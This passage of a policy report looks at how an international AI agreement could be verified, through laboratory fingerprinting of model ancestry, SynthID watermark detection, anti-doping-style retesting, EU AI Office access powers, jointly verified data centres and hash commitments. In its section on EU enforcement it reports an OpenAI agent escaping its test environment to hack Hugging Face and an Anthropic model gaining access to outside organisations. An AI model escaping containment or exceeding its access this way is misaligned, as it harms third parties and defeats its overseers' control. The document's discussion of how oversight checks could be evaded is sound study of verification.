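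The June 2018 figures come from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The proposal needed support from two thirds of the states that voted for or against, and it got 77%. If abstentions had counted, support would have been 62% and the proposal would have failed. In November 2018, Russia, Iran, China and Syria tried and failed to reverse the decision, according to a British ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2018). Members also adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27.

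The new team could establish facts, but it still had no authority to rule that Syria had broken the treaty. The member states decided how to respond. The team's first report, on Ltamenah, led the Executive Council to set the 90-day deadline in July 2020, with 29 votes, one more than it needed. When Syria missed the deadline, the members took away its right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW.

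These votes did not persuade the losing side. Russia maintained that the OPCW had exceeded its legal powers in 2018 and that Russia therefore owed the new team no cooperation. When the team asked Russia in 2022 for information about Douma, Russia repeated that argument and supplied no evidence. The suspension did not make Assad's government cooperate either. Assad's fall in December 2024 may give investigators access to people and records they could not reach before. The team published its fifth report in January 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

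An AI agreement should state from the start whether its secretariat may say who broke the rules. If members add that power later, during a dispute, the accused state can call it illegitimate however strong the evidence is.

### Three laboratories and a suspect model

For AI, designated laboratories would be most useful for deciding whether a released model descends from another. Suppose Alibaba had complained to a secretariat that Huawei had built Pangu from a Qwen model. The secretariat would already have tested laboratories in, say, the United States, China and Switzerland on models with known ancestry. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb for error-free trials, each laboratory would need about 300 correct results on unrelated pairs to show a false alarm rate below 1%. That is far more than the six samples in a chemical test, but a fingerprint program can compare two models in minutes or less.

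The secretariat would then send each laboratory five models with their names removed: Pangu, two that descend from Qwen, and two that do not. Suppose an honest laboratory flags 90% of copies and 5% of unrelated models (these numbers are invented), the laboratories make errors independently, and a finding requires two of the three to agree.

| Laboratories | Copies flagged | Unrelated models flagged |
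|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 97% | 0.7% |
| One clears every model | 81% | 0.25% |
| One accuses every model | 99% | 9.8% |

Three honest laboratories do much better than one. But if one of them accuses every model, the panel wrongly flags almost twice as many models as a single honest laboratory would. The two unrelated models included as decoys guard against this, because the laboratory would flag them too and expose its false accusations. If Pangu were also unrelated and the laboratory wanted to accuse it alone, it would have to guess which of the three unrelated models was Pangu.

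Unfortunately, the laboratory could probably tell which model it was testing. A chemist can identify a nerve agent without learning whose front door it came from, but an analyst would recognise Pangu at once by its unusual arrangement of experts, and could also compare its weights with the public files. The secretariat could scramble the weights without changing the model's behaviour, but good fingerprints are designed to work despite such changes. The secretariat would do better to have each laboratory submit its program and cut-off score before learning which models were in the case. It could then run the programs itself, so that a laboratory that recognised Pangu could not adjust the test.

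Agreement between laboratories can also mislead. Flinck, Kalliovirta and Vanninen (2023) found no statistically significant differences when 11 laboratories analysed the same control sample for chemical forensics, and the results were similar when the same software processed the data. With AI models, such agreement would be easy to get but would be weak evidence. Three laboratories running HonestAGI's program on Pangu would all have obtained 0.927, and all would have overestimated the score's significance if they trusted HonestAGI's comparison range. Approved laboratories should therefore use different methods, and the secretariat should judge each method by how well it performs on the decoys.

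In some ways, AI models would be easier to handle as evidence than chemical samples. Every copy of a model is identical, so laboratories could not blame a disagreement on uneven samples. The accused developer could also have a complete copy without using up any evidence. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether anyone has altered the file since inspectors collected it, but not whether the file is the model the developer runs.

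The system would be a poor fit for limits on training compute. OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* describes the laboratories' work as primarily qualitative: they mainly report whether a chemical is present. A compute limit depends on an amount. In addition, three laboratories that all rely on the developer's token count provide little more evidence than one. The system would not suit unreleased models either, because the secretariat could not safely send their weights to laboratories in rival states.

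Voting would also work differently. OPCW members could outvote Russia because there are more than 190 of them, and most had no direct part in the dispute. If an AI agreement began with only the ten states that train the largest models, a two-thirds rule would let any four block a finding. Admitting states that use AI but train no large models would make blocking harder, but the states with the most to lose might then refuse to join.

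## Publishing or withholding detection methods: watermark keys and stored samples

If a secretariat publishes the tests that approved laboratories run, the accused developer and everyone else can look for mistakes, which is how researchers discovered that HonestAGI's test often gave unrelated models high scores. But violators also learn what inspectors measure, and can sometimes alter a model so that it passes. A secret method stays useful for longer, but its results won't convince anyone who distrusts its owner, as with Scott Bessent's claim about "watermarks".

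Criminal courts have the same problem. Afroze (2026) complains that trade secrecy routinely shields facial recognition programs and DNA-matching software from the scrutiny that other expert evidence receives. A judge can at least order a company to disclose its software to the defence, but nobody could have ordered the US government to show its methods to Moonshot.

How much publication weakens a detection method depends on what the method measures. Wang and colleagues put the code for their weight fingerprint online, which probably weakened it little because the fingerprint is hard to remove without damaging the model. They could also compare it with rival methods because other researchers had published theirs. One of these, QueRE, gave a perfect similarity score to Llama 2 and an unrelated older model, but only 0.09 to Llama 2 and a model partly made from it. A list of trick questions would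 be much easier to defeat once developers had seen it. The secretariat could publish its way of choosing questions and keep only the current list secret, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm and hide the key.

### SynthID: a public algorithm with a secret key

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, which follows this principle. A language model normally gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes the source of the randomness. It combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a series of scoring rules, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The scores look random without the key, but anyone who has it can reproduce them.

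A knockout tournament then determines the next token. In a version with three rounds, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities and pairs them. The candidate with the higher score under the first rule wins each pair, and chance breaks ties. The second rule decides the next round and the third decides the final. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would mean drawing about a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate the result without drawing them.

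To test a passage, the key holder recalculates the scores of its tokens and takes the average. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, while watermarked text should average slightly more. For *N* scores, the strength of the evidence is:

z = 2√*N* × (average score − 0.5)

This simplifies a calculation in *TextSeal* (2026). A 200-token passage with 30 rounds has 6,000 scores. An average score of 0.515 gives a z of about 2.3, which about one in 100 unmarked passages would reach by chance. For 400-token passages, about one in 2,000 would reach the same average. The test therefore needs a fairly long passage, and one where the model had real choices of wording. Code often has to be exact, so it leaves much less room for a watermark.

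Google published the algorithm and a working version of the software, and outsiders have tested both. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) added the watermark to the answers of two open-weight models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They set the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked text.

| Text | Watermarked text detected |
|---|---|
| Prose, 200 tokens | 39% on both models |
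| Prose, 400 tokens | 56% and 59% |
| Code | Barely better than chance |

Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports another test, of an open-source version, in which the detector had a false alarm rate of 5.4% and returned "uncertain" 80% of the time. The detector also flagged a standard sentence from typing tests.

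The false alarm rate depends on how the operator sets the detector. Dathathri and colleagues also offer a detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text, but *TextSeal* rejects it because it cannot guarantee a false alarm rate. That guarantee is essential if the result could lead to someone being punished. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company that uses these watermarks has disclosed how it calibrated its detector.

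Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and the approach spread quickly in 2026. From 2 August, the EU required developers to mark AI-generated content so that machines could detect it. Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text on 14 August in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). This was more than three weeks after Bessent's claim, so it was probably not the watermark Bessent meant. Anthropic lets regulators, independent researchers, journalists and some others apply to use its detector, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

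Google went further in October by opening to the public a detector for content made with its own AI or its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The service covers four companies and bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Limiting queries makes it harder to learn about the detector by trial and error, but also harder for outsiders to measure its error rate.

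These detectors let more people check whether a text is watermarked, but the companies still control the keys and settings. Someone whose writing Claude's detector wrongly flagged would have to challenge the result through Anthropic. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could secretly give each customer a different key and use it to trace a text's source. Anthropic says its watermark cannot identify anyone, but outsiders cannot verify this without auditing the keys.

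The problem would be worse in a dispute between states. Suppose Anthropic accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers and offered its watermark as proof. A student model may pick up a trace of a watermark from its training text, and *TextSeal* presents a watermark meant partly to protect against distillation. But the detection rates in the table are for text that came directly from a watermarked model, so they do not show how often the test would detect the watermark in a student's output. Moonshot would also have to trust that Anthropic had not tried many keys and reported one that matched. At a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who tried 1,000 keys on an unmarked passage would expect about ten false matches.

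Anthropic could avoid this suspicion by giving its key to a secretariat before any dispute. The secretariat could then run the test itself, but a leaked key would compromise the watermark on everything Claude writes with it. Nemecek and colleagues mention a watermark that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can create. This kind would suit a treaty better if it proved reliable enough.

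### Anti-doping: keeping the sample until the test improves

Sports authorities handle the dilemma another way, by storing athletes' samples and retesting them with methods that did not exist at the time of the competition. Athletes know which substances are banned, but they cannot prepare for tests developed later. The World Anti-Doping Code allows retesting for up to ten years.

In 2016 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) re-tested samples from the 2008 Games in Beijing and the 2012 Games in London. It announced these results for the first two rounds:

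| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| First round: samples re-tested | 454 | 265 |
| First round: athletes who tested positive | 30 | 23 |
| Second round: samples re-tested | 386 | 138 |
| Second round: athletes who tested positive | 30 | 15 |

In total, 98 athletes tested positive from 1,243 samples, or about 8%. The IOC gave priority to medallists and to athletes who might compete in the next Games, so this figure can't be taken as the rate of doping among all competitors. Later rounds found more cases. By the end of the London programme, re-testing had revealed 73 violations and led to the loss of 31 medals. The authorities had recorded only nine violations around the time of the Games.

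Many of the athletes had taken old steroids such as turinabol. Newer tests could find traces that stay in the body for weeks, much longer than the traces laboratories had looked for before. Two scientists at Moscow's anti-doping laboratory had published a key method for detecting turinabol months before the London Games, yet it still caught athletes from those Games years later. Publication therefore does not always ruin a test. Athletes may not have read the paper, or may have assumed that the London laboratory was not using the method yet.

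Athletes can challenge a result in two ways. Officials divide each urine sample between two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask it to open the B sample and can watch or send a representative. If the B sample does not confirm the finding, the case normally ends. The athlete can also appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Switzerland. The Jamaican sprinter Nesta Carter appealed after his relay team, which included Usain Bolt, lost its 2008 gold medal because of a re-test. CAS found no reason to reject the result and dismissed the appeal in 2018.

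CAS has also rejected a test's statistics. In 2011 the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu tested positive for growth hormone, which the body also produces naturally, so the result depended on where scientists had set the limit. Veerpalu's experts challenged the data behind that limit. In 2013 CAS overturned his three-year ban, criticising the small sample, the possible exclusion of relevant data and the inadequate information about the statistical model. The judges thought there were many signs that Veerpalu had used the hormone, but they would not convict him because nobody had properly justified the limit. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) then revised its limits. The mistake would have been much harder to find if the data had been secret.

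### The Moscow laboratory

WADA accredits national laboratories and tests their competence, much as the OPCW does, but Moscow's laboratory still protected Russian athletes. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, was one of the two scientists who had published the turinabol method. An independent commission reported in 2015 that he had ordered 1,417 samples destroyed shortly before WADA's inspectors were due. WADA suspended the laboratory and later withdrew its accreditation.

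A second investigation, led by the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren, found that when the laboratory detected a banned substance in a Russian athlete's sample, staff told the sports ministry, which decided whether they should report it. At the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, staff and Russia's security service secretly replaced incriminating urine with clean urine. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had been involved in or benefited from the scheme.

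Proficiency tests could not reveal this, since the laboratory's scientists knew how to find drugs. Whistleblowers, including Rodchenkov himself after he left Russia, did much more to expose the scheme. One of them gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database in 2017. When Russia finally handed over the official records in January 2019, investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted and altered results. The IOC could also re-test Russian athletes' samples from Beijing and London because it had stored them in Switzerland.

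In February 2018, despite proof of a national scheme, CAS cleared 28 of 39 Russians who had appealed against sanctions over Sochi, because it found too little evidence against them individually. A treaty body could face the same difficulty if it proved that a government had helped developers hide training runs but could not show which models came from those runs.

### Weights as samples that never decay

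A developer that releases a model's weights in effect gives everyone a sample that never decays, so someone could examine the Kimi K2 weights from 2025 with a method invented in 2035. If laboratories in several countries kept copies, it would be useless for one of them to destroy its own. A secretariat could also store answers from models available only online and analyse them again as methods improve. In November 2026, for example, *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* presented tests that detected SynthID-Text watermarks in about 80% of cases, compared with 56% for an existing method.

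Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, however. If a secretariat ran 20 independent tests on an innocent model over ten years, each with a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 18%. The secretariat would need a stricter cut-off for re-tests, or a second test to confirm each positive result. The second test should use a different method, because a second copy of the weights would be identical to the first and could not serve as a B sample.

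Any duty to keep training records would also have to last as long as re-tests were possible. Otherwise, an innocent developer might face an accusation in the ninth year, having already deleted the logs that could clear it.

The main weakness of re-testing is that it may come too late. The IOC can give a medal to another athlete eight years later, but nobody can recall a model that people have already copied and used. Mark Daley writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that detecting a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information rather than warning. Re-testing could still deter a developer that expected to lose customers or market access years later, but probably not one that expected a decisive advantage within months. Re-testing also cannot cover unreleased weights unless the agreement requires developers to deposit them.

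### Sharing part of a method, or sharing it later

A secretariat could keep a method secret while it was in use and publish it after, say, two years. This would be relatively safe for released weights, because the developer cannot alter files that others have already downloaded, so publication would help only the makers of later models evade the test. But the accused state might face sanctions for two years because of a test it had never seen. Other researchers took 13 months to publish the main problem with HonestAGI's test, even though the method was public from the start. If publication were delayed, outside researchers could not start looking for such problems until the two years were over. The secretariat could postpone any penalty until publication, but a real violator would then also go two years without a penalty.

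Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, suggests that a panel handle sensitive tests of whether states could evade a monitoring system, to avoid publishing instructions for doing so. Its members would have security clearance or be trusted by both sides. They would publish their conclusions, with ranges of uncertainty, but not their methods. Daley also wants the sides to agree beforehand which kinds of cheating to test for, and wants the testers to disclose their funding and have others replicate their work. A similar panel could examine disputed models.

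The ranges would let governments see how strong the evidence was and decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Daley argues that how much risk to accept is always a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, and seismologists did not set either number. Publishing a range would also make it harder for opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

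Daley concedes that the panel cannot create shared confidence if the parties distrust its members, how it protects their information or how it describes its results. Suitable members would be hard to find, because the Chinese government would be wary of an expert with an American security clearance, and a Chinese expert who learned the methods might tell Chinese developers about them. Outsiders also could not check the panel's ranges. If the panel had chosen unsuitable comparison models, as HonestAGI did, it could publish a narrow but completely wrong range. Testing the panel with decoys, as with designated laboratories, would reduce this risk if the secretariat published how often the panel was right.

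A sealed test would let outsiders check the method afterwards. Before examining a model, the secretariat would write its program, choose the comparison models and cut-off score, and publish a checksum of the whole package. After announcing the result, it would release the package so that anyone could confirm that it matched the checksum. This would prevent the accused developer from preparing for the test and the secretariat from moving the cut-off to get the answer it wanted. Nemecek and colleagues also fixed their limits in advance when they measured whether watermarking made code worse, treating a change of up to five percentage points as equivalent. On one model the measured loss was 3.1 points, but the margin of error extended just past five, so they could not count that result as a clear pass.

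In August 2026 the auditing group AVERI tested Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from the evaluators. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that both sides still had to trust Google for part of the process.

Sealing a test prevents tampering but does not improve the test. Each test loses some of its value once the secretariat publishes it, so the secretariat would need a steady supply of new ones. It could ask laboratories in several countries to deposit tests and draw one by lot for each case, but each of those governments might then know the tests its own laboratory deposited.

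## Access to unreleased weights: the European AI Office and the jointly verified data centre

To examine an unreleased model thoroughly, analysts usually need its owner to give them access to the weights. Giving that access is riskier than handing over a blood sample or a piece of concrete, because an analyst who copied the weights would have the model itself, and so might the analyst's employer or government.

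Kimi K2, which Moonshot chose to publish, illustrates how much data a thief would have to copy. At one byte per weight, its 1 trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Running a model takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so with the computation used for training, a thief could generate about 46 trillion tokens, three times as many as the developer trained on. The owner might never learn of the theft and could not undo it.

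Any inspection requires a decision about where the weights are kept during the analysis and who controls the machines that hold them. European Union law already lets officials demand access, but for inspections between rival states there are only proposals, including one for a data centre that both sides have checked.

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical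 means, including source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds detailed rules to Article 92, which does not itself mention weights. Officials can request the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. Each request must set out the technical means, the conditions and a deadline. The regulation does not specify whether officials may take a copy of the weights away, so presumably each request would settle that. Working on the provider's machines would be much safer, since a store of copied weights in Brussels would attract spies from many countries.

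The Commission can tell the provider to switch off any logging of its evaluators' access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This stops the provider from learning the test questions and training the model to pass them. But the same logs could show that an evaluator had copied the weights, so switching them off could make theft harder to detect. Rival states would need a compromise, such as an encrypted log that neither side could open alone.

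The rules on outside experts address the problem UNSCOM had with borrowed staff. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the two have had contracts over at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's security arrangements. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

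The European Commission says it also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, at most three from any one country. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which allows the office to use its investigative powers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* gives two grounds for an alert: a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or it meets the Act's criteria for a model with systemic risk. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 of the 60.

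The second ground could involve model forensics. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model meets the criteria if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would exceed that threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, close to the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot reported for the much smaller K2. Whether the stricter rules apply to a model like K3 may therefore depend on its training token count, which nobody can read from the weights.

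Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Some developers might pay that to keep their weights secret. But the Commission can also act urgently to keep a model off the market if it finds initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

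The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* adds that the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, which would include an order for access. Under EU law a legal challenge does not automatically suspend a decision. A provider that objected to an order would therefore have to persuade the judges to suspend it before officials saw the weights, since winning the case later would not undo what the officials had learned.

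Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file, but they are not allowed to share it with the provider's employees. An AI agreement could borrow this arrangement almost unchanged. If Moonshot had faced such a procedure over K3, its outside experts could have examined Anthropic's logs without showing them to Moonshot.

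### Four months of questions

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers had already been required to comply for a year, during which the AI Office relied on technical dialogues with them, according to the European Commission. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, left the powers to evaluate models and fine their providers unchanged, but it changed what else the AI Office supervises. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office is now solely responsible for AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also has exclusive powers over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

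So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Commission then investigated two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific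 panel holds second regular meeting*, the scientific panel contributed questions, including whether there had been other escapes and what the companies had changed since.

By early December there were no public reports of an access order or a fine. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much compute a developer used. That capacity may be limited at present. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety.

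Four months of questions are weak evidence that the AI Office's powers don't work, because when it checks compliance, the Act requires it to request information first and evaluate the model only if the answers are insufficient. A more serious doubt is whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption excludes testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an open question. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can demand the closed weights of a model that Europeans already use, but not of one its developer is still testing. Enforcing an agreement to limit training would require access to both.

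Voluntary access can also be slow. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, and a developer could train a successor in that time.

### Why rivals would find this harder

The Commission collects the evidence, analyses it, decides whether a provider has broken the law and sets the fine. Companies tolerate one body doing all of this partly because EU courts can overturn its decisions, and member states already accept those courts' rulings. The United States and China have no court that both would trust with a dispute over their best models.

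The Commission also investigates companies, many of them foreign, so no member state has to defend itself. An EU government might not like the Commission examining the weights of Mistral, a French developer, but it does not expect the other members to use those weights in a war. American and Chinese officials would worry about that if the other country's inspectors examined their models.

The Commission has leverage over companies because those that refuse to cooperate can lose access to the European market and their customers there. It would not have this leverage over governments, whose secret military models have no customers. The Act also excludes systems that are exclusively for military or national security use.

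### A data centre that both sides have checked

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues look for verification methods that could work between rivals. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They also assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Since outside observation seldom reveals what a state computes, the state would have to help prove its own compliance.

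Under one proposal, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres that train or run AI. They would also create a mutually verified data centre to run privacy-preserving computations, which produce an agreed answer without revealing the data behind it. A model's owner could then allow tests on its weights without showing them to the testers.

Some chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a program runs and issues a signed statement identifying the program. This protects an owner who trusts the chip's manufacturer. Chinese developers could not be expected to trust American chips with their best models, nor American developers to trust Huawei chips with theirs. In a mutually verified data centre, both sides would check the hardware and code themselves.

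Neither side would accept a building the other had built alone, especially after American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment. The parties could build the centre together in a neutral country, one of the options Harack and colleagues discuss. Both sides would need to watch the construction and guard the site, because someone could tamper with the machines long after the first inspection.

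Checking the chips would be harder than checking the building. Suppose the centre needs 1,000 chips. The parties could buy 1,300, pick 300 at random and take them apart under microscopes, which destroys them. If someone had altered *k* of the 1,300 chips, the chance that all the altered ones escaped the sample would be about:

(1,000 ÷ 1,300)ᵏ

If 13 chips have been altered, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 3%. If only one has been altered, the chance of missing it is 77%, and one may be enough to leak a secret. Both figures assume that inspectors would recognise an altered chip. Sampling can deter widespread tampering, but the centre would still need to keep any altered chip from communicating with the outside, for example by using shielded rooms and no network connection.

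Running every test on both American and Chinese chips would help expose a chip that produced false results, since its results would differ from the other chip's. But it would not prevent leaks, and the weights could leak from two places instead of one. Harack and colleagues also stress that reliable verification usually requires checking the whole stack, from the chips to the software that runs on them. A flaw in any layer could undermine the rest.

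The owner could bring the weights on encrypted drives and enter the key only after both sides had approved the machines. It should not send the encrypted file over the internet, because a rival who had recorded the transfer could obtain the whole model by smuggling out only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. After the tests, both sides could watch staff destroy the drives and clear the machines' memory.

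The centre could run fingerprint tests or ask the model secret questions. The model's owner could read the program that handled the weights, to check that it didn't copy them, but would not see the questions. Harack and colleagues list this combination of transparent infrastructure and secret test content as good practice. AVERI's test of Gemini protected both sides' secrets in a similar way.

A more ambitious use of the centre would be to check a developer's declared number of training tokens. Developers usually save copies of a model during training. The centre could start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and see whether the result matched the next copy. 1,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could repeat 1% of Kimi K2's training in about 21 hours. If Moonshot had declared 5 trillion tokens instead of 15.5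 trillion, it would have had to invent training records that led to the same final weights, and at least one stretch would probably have failed the test.

Inspectors who repeated only a few stretches of training might miss the false one. They could improve their chances by choosing the stretches in which the weights changed most, and by checking that the first copy of the weights performed no better than random numbers. Because chips round numbers slightly differently, the repeated training would produce weights close to the next copy but not identical to it. The parties would need to agree on how large a difference to accept.

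When an examination ends, only the agreed result should leave the building. If each result were limited to a kilobyte, smuggling out a terabyte of weights this way would take a billion examinations. A kilobyte could still hold a valuable training secret, so the parties would also have to agree on what the result could contain.

Nobody could rely on this system today. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. The hardware still has to be developed, built and installed. They are less hopeful about regulating AI in weapons and about detecting AI emergencies, which they rate as only a maybe after five years. They describe their assumptions as pessimistic, and the technical ones mostly are. But their forecast depends on governments making that effort, and rivals would have to start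 spending money on the centre long before they knew whether they would sign an agreement.

Cryptography already allows computers to verify things for each other online, which is encouraging but only partly relevant. People who bank online trust their own computer and worry about strangers on the network, whereas each side in a mutually verified data centre would worry about the computer itself.

### Four ways to give analysts access

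| Arrangement | Risk of losing the weights | What analysts could do | Main reason to doubt the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the owner's site | Moderate to low | Test the weights, read records and interview staff | The owner controls the machines |
| Neutral facility | Low if the checks work, very high if they fail | Test the weights and repeat parts of the training | Hidden flaws in the hardware |
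| Sealed escrow | Low until someone opens it | Nothing before a dispute, then the same as at a neutral facility | The owner may have deposited the wrong file |
| Queries through an interface | Very low, though answers can be used for distillation | Test behaviour only | A different model may be answering |

Inspectors at the owner's site could learn the most, because they could compare the weights with training logs and ask engineers about anything odd. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on a version of this called embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The Commission is still asking who should qualify, what evaluators could publish, when a developer could censor their reports, and whether evaluators should have to wait before taking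 another job. Rivals would have to answer these questions too, and would also have to worry that the owner had loaded a harmless model onto the machine before the inspectors arrived.

A neutral facility would reduce that worry but not remove it, since the owner would still choose which file to bring. The facility would also be a tempting target if it held the best models from several countries at once. Wiping the machines after each examination would limit the damage from a break-in.

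Escrow would avoid most examinations. The owner would deposit an encrypted copy of the weights, and the secretariat would open it only if a serious dispute arose. Escrow also suits re-testing, because the model will probably have little commercial value by the time better methods exist. The difficulty is deciding who holds the key. A standard technique splits a key into, say, five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. If the owner and its main rival each held one share and three neutral states held the others, neither rival could block an inspection, but the neutral states could open the file without the consent of either. If the owner's share were always required, the owner could block any inspection.

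Querying a model through an interface would be the easiest form of access to agree on. An inspector could train another model on the answers, but a limit of a few thousand queries would greatly restrict this and still allow plenty of testing. Zhang and colleagues' test for related models needs only 40 questions, while the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February involved more than 16 million exchanges. The bigger problem is that inspectors could not be sure which model had answered. A developer could secretly pass their questions to a different one, as Anthropic says Moonshot did with some customers' requests.

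It would make sense for rival states to query models for routine checks, keep the weights in escrow, and open them in a neutral facility if a dispute became serious. Until such a facility exists, inspectors would probably have to work at the owner's site and accept that the other side might doubt what they saw.

### Tying the file to the model in use

All four arrangements need a way to show that the inspectors have examined the right model. A cryptographic hash, a particularly secure kind of checksum, can provide part of the proof. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A developer could deposit each model's hash with the secretariat without revealing anything useful about the weights. If the developer later brought a file to an inspection, the secretariat would compute its hash and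 check whether it matched the deposited one.

Deposited hashes would also show that a file existed by a certain date, which could have helped in the Kimi K3 dispute. Suppose Moonshot had deposited the hash of each saved copy as it trained K3, then offered a copy from June as evidence that Fable had added little. Nobody could have dismissed that copy as a later fabrication. Moonshot would have had to deposit the hashes before anyone accused it, so an agreement should require routine deposits.

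Hashing can also limit how much of a model the owner has to reveal. The developer divides the file into blocks, hashes each one, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single code remains. If a one-terabyte file is divided into a million blocks, an inspector who receives one block needs only about 20 other hashes to confirm that it belongs to the file. The owner could therefore hand over just the attention weights, which the GhostSpec fingerprint uses. Nobody could run the model with those alone, and the owner would keep back the experts, which contain most of the parameters in a model like Kimi K2.

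The hash cannot show that the developer actually uses the file it deposited. Inspectors could test this by sending the same questions to the public service and to the deposited model, with the usual randomness switched off. If the developer used a different model for a share *p* of requests, and its answers were noticeably different, the chance of catching it with *n* questions would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

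If 1% of answers came from a model other than the deposited one, 300 questions would give a 95% chance of receiving at least one such answer. But the developer must not be able to tell the inspectors' questions from those of ordinary customers, or it could use the deposited model for the inspectors and another model for everyone else. If a model has no public service, the verification hardware that Harack and colleagues propose might instead record the hash of whatever weights a machine loads.

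A mismatched hash doesn't prove cheating either. Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and they update them frequently. Each change produces a new hash, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. The secretariat would have to accept declared updates and use fingerprints to check that each one was a modified version of the last.

Finally, a perfect match does not show how much computation went into the model, or whether the developer has another model that it never declared. To find an undeclared model, inspectors would need leads from power readings, chip sales or whistleblowers, and intelligence services would often get those leads first.

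## Information barriers: from warhead measurements to AI compliance reports

Even if nobody can copy a model's weights, the results of an examination may give away its developer's secrets. The developer will therefore want a very short report, although a suspicious government will want a detailed one.

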